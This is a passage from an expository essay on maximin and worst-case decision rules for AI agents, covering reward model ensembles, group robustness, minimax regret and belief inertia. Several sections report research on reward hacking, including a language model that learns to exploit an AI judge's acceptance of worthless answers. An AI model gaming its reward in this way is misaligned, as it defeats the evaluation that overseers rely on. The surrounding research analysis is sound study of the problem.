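apart from any error that is the same for all candidates. With *s* at 1, the limit is 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million, so it grows slowly. It gives no comfort about rare disasters, though, because these are exactly the extreme errors that the assumption excludes.

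An omission is also harmless if the search never reaches it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model to solve math problems, rewarded only by an AI judge that sometimes accepted worthless answers. In 33 runs, they first taught the model to give 14 kinds of worthless answer at various low rates, and in 12 of them it later exploited at least one kind. In all 12, the kind it exploited first had the highest product of two numbers, how often the model gave that kind of answer at the start and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind in only 6.

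The model exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its batch to earn a reward. These runs used single judges and planted flaws, so they don't show how common the link is elsewhere. They support the argument, though, because the model exploited a flaw only when it could reach it and the flaw earned more reward than the alternatives.

### How much an objective must specify

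Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about an agent that knows its environment and maximizes one fixed reward function. The function is an imperfect version of what the designers want. If the agent's average true performance is to reach a safety threshold *V*, the function must contain at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

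$$\frac{1}{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(V,b)$$

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent can deliberately bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. *b* is the average true result of maximizing a reward that has nothing to do with the designers' preferences, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities *V* and *b*.

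With *V* at 0.5, *b* at 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the function needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If *b* were one in a billion, it would need 14 million bits. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that it is, using the example of an agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome there is a full record of everything that happens, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designers might need millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

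The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. In a second version, similar outcomes share a reward, but each group's reward is still independent of the others. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, which should make them easier to convey.

Under these conditions, a capable agent can choose harmful outcomes even if they don't look especially good. It is enough that the agent can reach outcomes far from ordinary ones, that most of these are bad, and that the objective contains too little information to tell them apart. Random behavior is safer because it rarely leads to unusual outcomes.

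The result doesn't directly cover maximin agents, because it requires a reward function that is fixed beforehand. A maximin agent can behave as if it maximized some mixture of the reward functions in its set, but the mixture depends on what the environment allows. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designers convey, some reward function improves on uninformed behavior if the agent optimizes it only weakly. This fits the pattern with quantilizers, where moderate selection improved the true result and strong selection ruined it.

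### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons to predict how much people would like an answer. With enough training, the language model produces answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called overoptimization or reward hacking. One defense is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. The reward models act as the scenarios in a plausible set. Scoring each answer this way is more cautious than using the single worst reward model for the whole policy, because different answers can have different worst models, as in a rectangular set.

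In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, so they could see when higher scores stopped meaning better answers. In some tests they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

In the first test, the agent picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. When it ranked each answer by the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble, no overoptimization appeared. Ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with mislabeled data. When reinforcement learning changed the language model, using the lowest score reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.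 With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers got noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues noted that the method protects against an overrated answer only if at least one reward model doesn't overrate it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found cases where every reward model in the ensemble overrates the same answer. They built 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models and fine-tuning each one five times, so they could compare ensembles of five that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that didn't.

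Ensembles did better when their reward models had different pretraining. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. A still larger reward model was used to judge which summary was better.

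But several bad habits survived:

- When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data, for both preferred and rejected answers.
- When the goal was good summaries, they became twice as long and copied much more of the original text.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The ensemble in these tests averaged its scores. Only three of its five members pushed lists up to 50% when used alone, so using the lowest score might have worked better there. It probably would not have helped with the other habits, which appeared with every member. Overall, Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked less well than other ways of combining scores, although it did slightly better than averaging for summaries when the reward models were small.

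More recent work measures how much different models' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. Instead, all nine were wrong on 51, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

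For a maximin agent, how often all the members fail together matters more than how similar they are on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A single dissenting model can bring down the lowest score even when it would lose a vote. The selection argument then applies to the other 1.6% of questions, because an agent that searches for high scores is looking for the cases where no model dissents.

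Direct comparisons haven't shown a clear advantage for using a panel's lowest score. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing by the judges' lowest score gave a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, compared with 10.0% for the average score and 7.5% for the best single judge. A perfect chooser would have reached 36.7%. The difference between the lowest and average scores could easily be due to chance, and the model that wrote the answers was very weak. A panel can also fail under longer optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined score of several evaluators improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy on math problems fell.

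Five reward models are a very small set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead uses every reward function that has a given correlation with the stated reward when a trusted policy is acting. Its guarantee requires the true reward to be in this set. It also requires the new policy to stay within situations that the trusted policy visits, because the correlation does not constrain the reward in any others.

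One of their experiments tested a set with the wrong kind of variation. A version of their agent considered only rewards that combine features the designers had listed, such as the speed and acceleration of cars. This version did best when the researchers judged it by the worst reward of that type, but its performance declined when the reward could include unlisted features. The version with the broader set hardly declined. In a separate test with a language model, using an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward only slightly above that of the trusted policy.

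### Attacks that nobody trained for

Adversarial training applies maximin to programs that classify images. During training, an opponent changes each image to cause as many mistakes as possible, within a set of permitted changes. The usual set allows small changes to every pixel. It leaves out fog and slight warping, which can change many pixels by a lot while leaving the object easy for a person to recognize. Raising the limit is a poor way to include them, because it would also allow changes that make the object unrecognizable.

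In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) created a set of attacks, four of them new, to test defenses against alterations they hadn't trained on. They found that the defenses of the time provided little robustness to these attacks, and that the usual tests with small pixel changes measured robustness too narrowly.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) also used this kind of test, with fog, snow, image compression and warping as the unseen attacks, and reported that a different training objective improved performance on them. Protection can therefore extend beyond the set an agent trained on, but it isn't guaranteed there. Researchers also chose the "unseen" attacks, so a good result on them may not carry over to others. These experiments tested image classifiers from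 several years ago and don't settle how well current systems would do.

### Groups that nobody named

A program with high average accuracy can still do badly for a small group. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, deals with this by including every mixture of some named groups in the plausible set. In effect, the program minimizes the highest loss of any group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had, since the mix of tests may change after training.

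Naming the right groups is not enough if there are few examples of them. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a program trained this way can do well on a small group's training examples and still fail on new ones. Shiori Sagawa and coauthors dealt with this in 2020 by stopping training early and strongly penalizing large weights in the network, which makes it harder to memorize a few examples. The original method's plausible set had a radius of zero around each group's data, so it did not allow for new examples differing from the training examples.

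A group that nobody has identified is a bigger problem. Suppose a program's worst case is calculated over all mixtures of two groups, A and B. The program's error rate is 12% for B. For A, it is 5% for nine people in ten and 60% for the tenth, which averages 10.5%. The worst mixture is all B, with an error rate of 12%. No mixture can give that last tenth of A more than a tenth of the weight, so the calculated worst case stays at 12% even though the error rate would be 60% in a population made up entirely of those people. Training would also concentrate on B, where the error rate is much lower than theirs.

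Group DRO still depends on someone labeling the groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), for example, assumes a group label for every training example, though not for new cases.

The capped set behind conditional value at risk is an alternative that needs no labels. With *q* at 5%, it includes every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of it, so it covers the hidden tenth of A. But because the program gets 11.25% of all cases wrong, which is more than 5%, the set also includes a population made up entirely of the program's mistakes, and the program's worst-case error rate is 100%. Every other program that gets at least 5% of cases wrong has the same worst-case error rate, so maximin can't rank them.

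## When the set takes in too much

If an agent's set includes too many scenarios, its options may have equally bad worst cases, like the programs that all had the same worst-case error rate. The agent may also do nothing, or take extensive precautions it doesn't need. If it trains on the worst cases in the set, it may learn the wrong thing, because some of those cases are impossible or come from errors in the data.

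Suppose a program decides each morning what to do with an old bridge. Opening it earns 10, having a crew inspect and repair it first reduces that to 4, and keeping it closed earns 0. A death counts as −1,000, whatever else happens. Each row of the table adds one scenario to the set.

| Scenario added | Open | Inspect first | Keep closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridge | 10 | 4 | 0 | Open |
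| A crack that the crew would find | −1,000 | 4 | 0 | Inspect |
| A crack that the crew would miss | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | Keep closed |
| An ambulance that has to cross | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | None |

Any of these could happen on a real bridge, and the worst-case values are the same whether cracks are common or occur in one bridge in a million. If cracks are that rare, even the inspections are a waste, since they use up 60% of what the bridge could earn.

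### Inaction can be dangerous too

Closing the bridge looked safe only while the set included no scenario with an ambulance. The delivery robot could always earn 0 by staying in its depot, but many agents have no such option. For example, a program that controls a patient's insulin can't avoid harm by doing nothing.

If the options tie, the program still has to pick one, because the bridge will be either open or closed in the morning. Its choice may then depend on something as arbitrary as which option comes first in the code. The program has no mentor to ask, unlike a pessimistic Bayesian agent, which can ask its mentor when all its policies are worthless in the worst case.

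One way to break the tie is to compare each option's second-worst scenario, then its third-worst, and so on. The second-worst value is −1,000 for opening the bridge, 4 for inspecting it and 0 for closing it, so the program inspects. But the result depends on how the designers divide up the scenarios. If they list a missed crack in a pier and a missed crack in the deck separately, inspecting has two scenarios at −1,000 and closing has only one, so the program closes the bridge.

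The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises this kind of problem against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A shorter piece from the Cato Institute adds that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein objects that in the relevant cases every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids all of them.

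The simplest case has two options and two scenarios. Acting loses 10 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while not acting loses 10 in B and nothing in A. With both scenarios in the set, each option has a worst-case value of −10. Choosing by coin toss raises the worst-case expected value to −5, but few people would want a regulator to decide drug approvals at random.

Maximin gives somewhat more guidance than the principle Sunstein criticizes, because it compares how bad the worst cases are instead of forbidding every option that could lead to disaster. If acting loses 10 in scenario A and not acting loses 11 in scenario B, the agent acts. But the choice then depends on a difference of 1 between two estimated losses, even if A is a thousand times as likely as B, and such estimates are often little more than guesses for remote disasters.

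### Remote disasters

Maximin can also go wrong when only one option carries a risk of disaster. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which he can take only by catching a plane that might crash. The worst outcome of staying in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, so maximin picks New York, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi thinks it extremely irrational to let one's behavior depend entirely on a bad event, however unlikely one thinks it is.

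In these examples, the set contains outcomes. If it contains probabilities instead, flying can have the better worst case. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 10 and death −1,000,000. If the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, the Chicago job has a worst-case value of about 99. The New Yorker stays home only if the set allows a crash probability above about one in 11,000. But a single far-fetched scenario, such as a bomb on the plane, is enough to raise the limit that high. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to any set that contains such scenarios, whether its members are outcomes or probabilities.

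Harsanyi also argues that people who use maximin can't avoid using probabilities, because they act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one. This describes the New Yorker's reasoning but not the choice between acting and not acting. In that choice, the agent treats scenario A as certain when it evaluates acting and scenario B as certain when it evaluates not acting, so no single set of probabilities matches its reasoning.

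Harsanyi was reviewing *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, but he did not recommend it for every choice. He thought it reasonable when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, can guarantee an outcome acceptable enough that they care little about getting more, and have only other options that could lead to unacceptable outcomes. He later said that the lack of probabilities played only a minor role.

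In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core precautionary principle" on these conditions and added that the outcomes must be realistic. Writers on precaution broadly agree on some such requirement, which Henry Shue, one of them, calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, anyone could counter an imagined disaster from acting by imagining another from not acting.

This reply deals with Harsanyi's own examples. Airlines' accident records are good evidence about the risk of flying, and the New Yorker cares a lot about getting the better job, so Rawls's conditions don't hold and the New Yorker shouldn't use maximin. A designer can also use the conditions to decide when to use a different rule altogether, which no choice of plausible set makes possible.

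For the bridge, the reply mostly restates the problem. Until someone thinks of the ambulance, keeping the bridge closed is acceptable, the possible earnings are trivial compared with a death, and nobody knows how often crews miss a crack. All of Rawls's conditions therefore hold, and the answer depends only on whether a missed crack is realistic. Deciding which scenarios are realistic is the same as deciding which ones belong in the plausible set.

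Harsanyi also argues that maximin gives reasonable answers only where maximizing expected value would do as well or almost as well. Suppose the program has to choose between inspecting the bridge and closing it. An expected-value maximizer closes it if the probability of a missed crack is above about 0.4%. If the threshold for "realistic" is the same, the two rules agree. If the threshold is 0.01%, a program using maximin will sometimes close a bridge that should be open. As a defender of maximin could point out, it is easier to judge whether a probability is above a threshold than to estimate it exactly, but the right threshold still depends on what is at stake.

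Other philosophers have questioned the foundations of such principles. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigational systems match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion supports these principles better than aversion to unknown probabilities. It also describes versions that give more weight to the worst scenarios without ignoring the rest, so a remote disaster doesn't have to determine the choice by itself.

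### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, which affects robots moving through crowds. The robot's planner predicts where people might walk and looks for a path that avoids them. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that the robot may also make unnecessary maneuvers.

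One problem is that a person's possible positions spread out quickly, much as pessimism compounds over the steps of a long task. Someone walking at 1.3 meters per second could be anywhere within 6.5 meters of where they started after five seconds, and a few circles of that size are enough to cover a busy hall.

Better predictions would shrink the circles, but even perfect ones might not let the robot move. In a dense crowd there may be no gap wide enough unless someone steps aside. People usually do, but a planner that predicts their paths independently of the robot's doesn't account for this. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore modeled how people and the robot avoid each other, and studied navigation in dense crowds over 488 runs. On recordings of real crowds, a later method of this kind was about as safe and efficient as the people were. Sathyamoorthy,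 Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, instead had the robot predict where it might freeze or get in people's way and make a limited detour around that zone.

These planners don't all assume a strict worst case, so they show how too many threatening possibilities can paralyze a robot but don't test maximin itself. A maximin robot would be harder to free, because adding scenarios in which people step aside can't raise the worst-case value. Its designers would have to remove the scenarios in which nobody makes room, and the set might then leave out a pedestrian who doesn't step aside because they're looking at a phone.

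### Impossible mazes

An agent that learns from worst cases can also fail because it can't learn anything from them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal among obstacles. Another program, the adversary, placed the obstacles, the goal and the agent. In maximin training, the adversary's task was to make the agent's reward as low as possible, so it had an incentive to build mazes with no route to the goal. In those mazes the agent earned nothing whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn from.

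If the set includes even one unsolvable maze, the maximin rule scores an agent that can solve every other maze the same as one that never moves, because both have the same worst case. A doom hypothesis causes the same problem in a union.

Dennis and colleagues' solution was to change the criterion to minimax regret, which Leonard Savage had proposed in 1951:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in C}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi')]-\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]\Big)$$

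The expression in parentheses is the regret of policy π in scenario *P*. In an unsolvable maze, even the best policy earns nothing, so every policy has zero regret and the maze doesn't affect the choice. The same is true of a doom hypothesis. A hard but solvable maze still affects the choice, because an agent that can't solve it has high regret.

Finding the best policy for every maze would take too long, so the researchers put a second agent in each maze. The adversary's reward was the second agent's score minus the first agent's, so it was highest for mazes that only the second agent could solve. Because quick solutions scored higher, the easiest of these mazes gave the adversary the largest reward. As the first agent improved, the adversary had to build harder mazes.

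The researchers then tested the agents on layouts that none had seen in training, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in two of the hardest layouts.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 40% | 18% |
| Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| Random obstacles | 0% | 0% |

In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited its strength for the first 300 rounds. Once they lifted the limit, the maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-based adversary kept the task possible. These agents were small, and even the best failed most of the time in the two hard mazes.

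More recent work applies minimax regret to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and each maze's reward is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may not correct it. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose the mazes where this mouse fails.

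Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the mazes in the set. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. In their experiments, the cheese was away from the corner in anything from one maze in 100,000 to one in ten:

- With randomly chosen mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the share was about 10%.
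- All the regret-based methods taught it the right goal at 1%.
- The most advanced method, which knew the best possible score for each maze, worked at every share they tried.

The regret-based methods failed if the adversary could neither find nor create a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so minimax regret doesn't help when the set is too narrow. In most runs with maximin adversaries, about 80% of the mazes that the adversary kept for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

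### What minimax regret gives up

Dennis and colleagues give an example in which maximin and minimax regret pick different policies. One policy earns 0 in both scenarios, and the other earns 100 in the first scenario and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that always earns 0, because the other's worst result is −1. Minimax regret picks the other policy, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always earns 0.

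Few people would object to risking 1 to gain 100. But a minimax-regret agent would still choose the second policy if it earned 1,000 or −900, since a regret of 900 is less than a regret of 1,000. The agent gives up the highest guaranteed earnings in return for a limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy. A far-fetched scenario with an enormous prize can also determine its choice, just as a far-fetched disaster can determine a maximin agent's.

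Minimax regret doesn't answer Harsanyi's or Sunstein's objection either. If the set includes a certain plane crash, going to Chicago has a regret of more than a million, while staying in New York has a regret of at most 90. The New Yorker stays home because the crash is avoidable. In Sunstein's example, acting and not acting both have a largest regret of 10, so they still tie. Minimax regret discounts scenarios in which the agent's choice makes no difference, but it doesn't discount scenarios for being unlikely.

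Adding an option can also change the agent's choice among the others. Suppose a seller at a market can offer sandwiches, which earn 5 in sun and 3 in rain, or soup, which earns 2 in sun and 5 in rain. The largest regret is 2 for sandwiches and 3 for soup, so the seller chooses sandwiches. If the seller could also offer umbrellas, which earn 0 in sun and 9 in rain, the largest regrets would be 6 for sandwiches, 4 for soup and 5 for umbrellas. The seller would switch to soup, even though umbrellas aren't chosen. Under maximin, the seller would choose sandwiches in both cases.

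Finally, the agent needs an accurate estimate of how well the best policy would do in each scenario. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' practical methods based this estimate on the highest score the agent had reached in a maze. In a task with keys and chests, agents seldom reached a high score by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate could be too low. One regret-based method then did worse than training on random mazes.

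### Errors and outliers in the data

A program that learns to classify cases can be no more robust than an ordinary one if its plausible set is too flexible. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied divergence balls, in which an opponent can change the weight of each training example separately. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the opponent gives more weight to the mistakes, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one. In a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, ordinary error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become about 38%, 50% and 66%. The order stays the same, so the program with the lowest worst-case error rate also has the lowest ordinary one.

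In practice, programs train on a smoother loss that is easier to minimize. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a program choosing between two classes, robust training then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. This can make the program more sensitive to outliers without making it more robust to a change in the data.

Their remedy was to let the opponent change only how common each named group is, as group DRO does. Hu and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on simple linear models, over 50 random splits of each data set. In the table, the groups are the classes the program has to recognize. Each cell gives the ordinary error rate, then the error rate for the worst mix of classes that a radius of 0.5 allows.

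| Data | Ordinary training | Reweighting examples | Reweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Letters | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
| Satellite images | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

Reweighting single examples made no difference for the census records and made things worse for the satellite images. Reweighting groups lowered the worst-case error rate a lot for two of the data sets, but raised the ordinary error rate for all three. The test favored group reweighting because it measured robustness to the same changes that group reweighting trains for.

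Outliers cause problems for other robust methods too. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, used the capped set behind conditional value at risk, which makes a program concentrate on the cases it fits worst, and these tend to include the mislabeled ones. On records for predicting whether people would reoffend, the robust program was less accurate than an ordinary one, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 cases that ordinary models fit worst, the robust program became accurate and stable. When they then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, ordinary training did slightly worse and robust training did much worse.

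Their method, DORO, ignores the small fraction of cases with the highest losses and then applies robust training to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), which adapts the idea, calls this an "optimistic" layer. In the earlier example of ten losses, the worst 20% averaged 15. Ignoring the largest loss, 20, lowers that average to about 7.3. The table shows each program's accuracy on the group it served worst.

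| Data | Ordinary training | Capped set | Capped set with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Face photos | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

For the online comments, the margins of error of all three methods overlap. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to pick the best version of each program, which a designer without those labels couldn't do. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the DORO algorithm has no proof that it converges and can fail even at estimating an average.

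Choosing how much to ignore is also hard. In the face photos, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. In one test, DORO was most accurate on the worst-off group when it ignored 0.5% of the cases, and ignoring too many made it less accurate on that group. A mislabeled photo and a correctly labeled photo of someone unusual can produce the same high loss, so a program that uses only losses to decide what to ignore may discard photos of the people it was supposed to protect.

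## Whether evidence can shrink the set

Evidence does not always narrow an overly broad set of scenarios, so the problem may not be temporary. Some sets do shrink. The radius of a Wasserstein ball, for example, can decrease as data accumulate. Others stay the same width however much evidence arrives, and some get wider. A maximin agent may also never collect the evidence that would narrow its set.

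### Updating every member

The usual way to learn with a set of probability distributions is to update each one separately by Bayes' rule. Vallinder calls this imprecise conditionalization in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. It removes only the distributions that gave the evidence a probability of zero, so the number of distributions stays almost the same. The range of probabilities narrows only if the remaining distributions move closer together.

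Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent's probability that it favors heads ranges from 10% to 90%. Heads is nine times as likely with a coin that favors heads as with one that favors tails, so each head multiplies the odds of a heads-favoring coin by nine. After one head the range is 50% to 98.8%, and after three it is 98.8% to 99.98%.

If the range had started at 0 to 100%, it would still be 0 to 100% after any number of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a short proof. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 100%, and the probabilities in between still cover the whole range after updating. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

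### The imprecise beta model

With only two possible coins, leaving out the extreme probabilities solves the problem. It doesn't when the unknown is a rate that could have any value. Suppose a farm has tested a new pump ten times and it started eight times. A standard model estimates the chance that it will start next time as

$$\frac{\gamma\lambda+h}{\lambda+n}$$

where *h* is the number of successes in *n* trials, γ is the estimate before any trials, and λ is the prior strength, which is the number of trials that the first estimate counts for. If λ is 2 and γ can be anything between 0 and 1, the estimate after the ten trials lies between 8/12 and 10/12. The table shows how the range depends on the highest prior strength in the set.

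| Results | Strength up to 2 | Strength up to 100 | Any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 66.7% to 83.3% | 7.3% to 98.2% | 0 to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 78.4% to 80.4% | 40% to 90% | 0 to 100% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 79.8% to 80.0% | 72.7% to 81.8% | 0 to 100% |

In the last column, the range of estimates across the set doesn't narrow, even though every member updates on the evidence. A member that starts at 1% with a strength of a million is still at 1.1% after 800 successes in 1,000 trials. With enough trials at that success rate, it would get close to 80%, but members with much greater strength would still have barely moved.

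Vallinder proved that restricting the starting estimates doesn't let evidence shrink the set. If every member has to start between 10% and 90%, members with strong enough priors still cover that whole range after any results. The range can even grow. After ten successes in ten trials, members with very weak priors are close to 100%, while some with very strong priors are still near 10%.

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) explains that the remedy is to cap the prior strength. The first row of the table shows that the probabilities in a capped set can start out covering the whole range from 0 to 1 for the next trial and still narrow with evidence. But the evidence doesn't determine the cap, which Bradley treats as a matter of how cautious someone wants to be in forming opinions. The farm needs 18 trials to narrow the range to ten percentage points with a cap of 2, and 900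 trials with a cap of 100.

The philosopher James Joyce, who thinks a set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, accepts belief inertia in such cases. In his view, someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how flips should change their opinion of it. Vallinder replies that the same reasoning would leave people unable to learn about almost anything, and that restricting the set to prevent this would go beyond the evidence, which the set was meant to avoid. This objection is serious for Joyce but less so for a designer willing to defend a cap as an assumption.

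Even the capped set assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter. Without that assumption, the set could include distributions under which each success makes the next one less likely, and the range would again stay at 0 to 100%.

A low cap has the opposite danger. The range shows only how much the starting estimates still matter, and is not a margin of error. If the pump's true rate is 80% and the cap is 2, the bottom of the range after 1,000 trials will be above the true rate nearly half the time, so an agent that treated it as a guaranteed minimum would often be wrong.

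Another possible remedy is to drop members that predicted the evidence badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this idea but notes that nobody has worked out the details. Suppose the farm allows any prior strength but drops every member that assigned the results less than 1% of the probability the best member did. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be about 76% to 84%. The farm would then have to choose the cutoff instead of the cap on prior strength.

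### Dilation

Learning a fact can also widen the range of probabilities for another event, an effect called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman discussed an example in 1993. Someone flips a fair coin twice, but the second flip may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance that both land heads could be anything from 0 to 50%. Seeing the first flip therefore widens the chance of heads on the second from exactly 50% to anything from 0 to 100%.

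| Chance of two heads | Chance of heads on the second flip if the first is heads | Chance of heads on the second flip if the first is tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |

Before the first flip, the second flip has a 50% chance of heads in every scenario. After the first flip, that chance ranges from 0 to 100% across the scenarios, whichever way the coin landed.

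Suppose a maximin agent can buy a ticket that costs 40 dollars and pays 100 if the second flip is heads. Before the first flip, the expected gain is 10 dollars in every scenario. Once the agent has seen the first flip, the worst-case expected gain is −40 dollars, so the agent refuses the ticket. If the seller offers the ticket only after the first flip, the agent would pay up to 10 dollars to avoid seeing that flip. An expected-value maximizer would never pay to avoid information in a case like this, because free information doesn't lower the expected value of its choices, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967.

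The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation is a sign of something wrong with using sets. In his puzzle, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, and your probability for heads goes from 50% to a range of 0 to 100%. Yet seeing a claim you know nothing about doesn't seem to tell you anything about how the coin landed.

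White also pointed out that you would have ended up with the same range if the denial had been facing up. You knew this beforehand, so it seems you should have had that range all along. This argument uses the Reflection Principle, which requires people's current beliefs to match what they expect to believe later. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that combining the principle with Joyce's account of sets can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of sets need a good reason to reject the principle.

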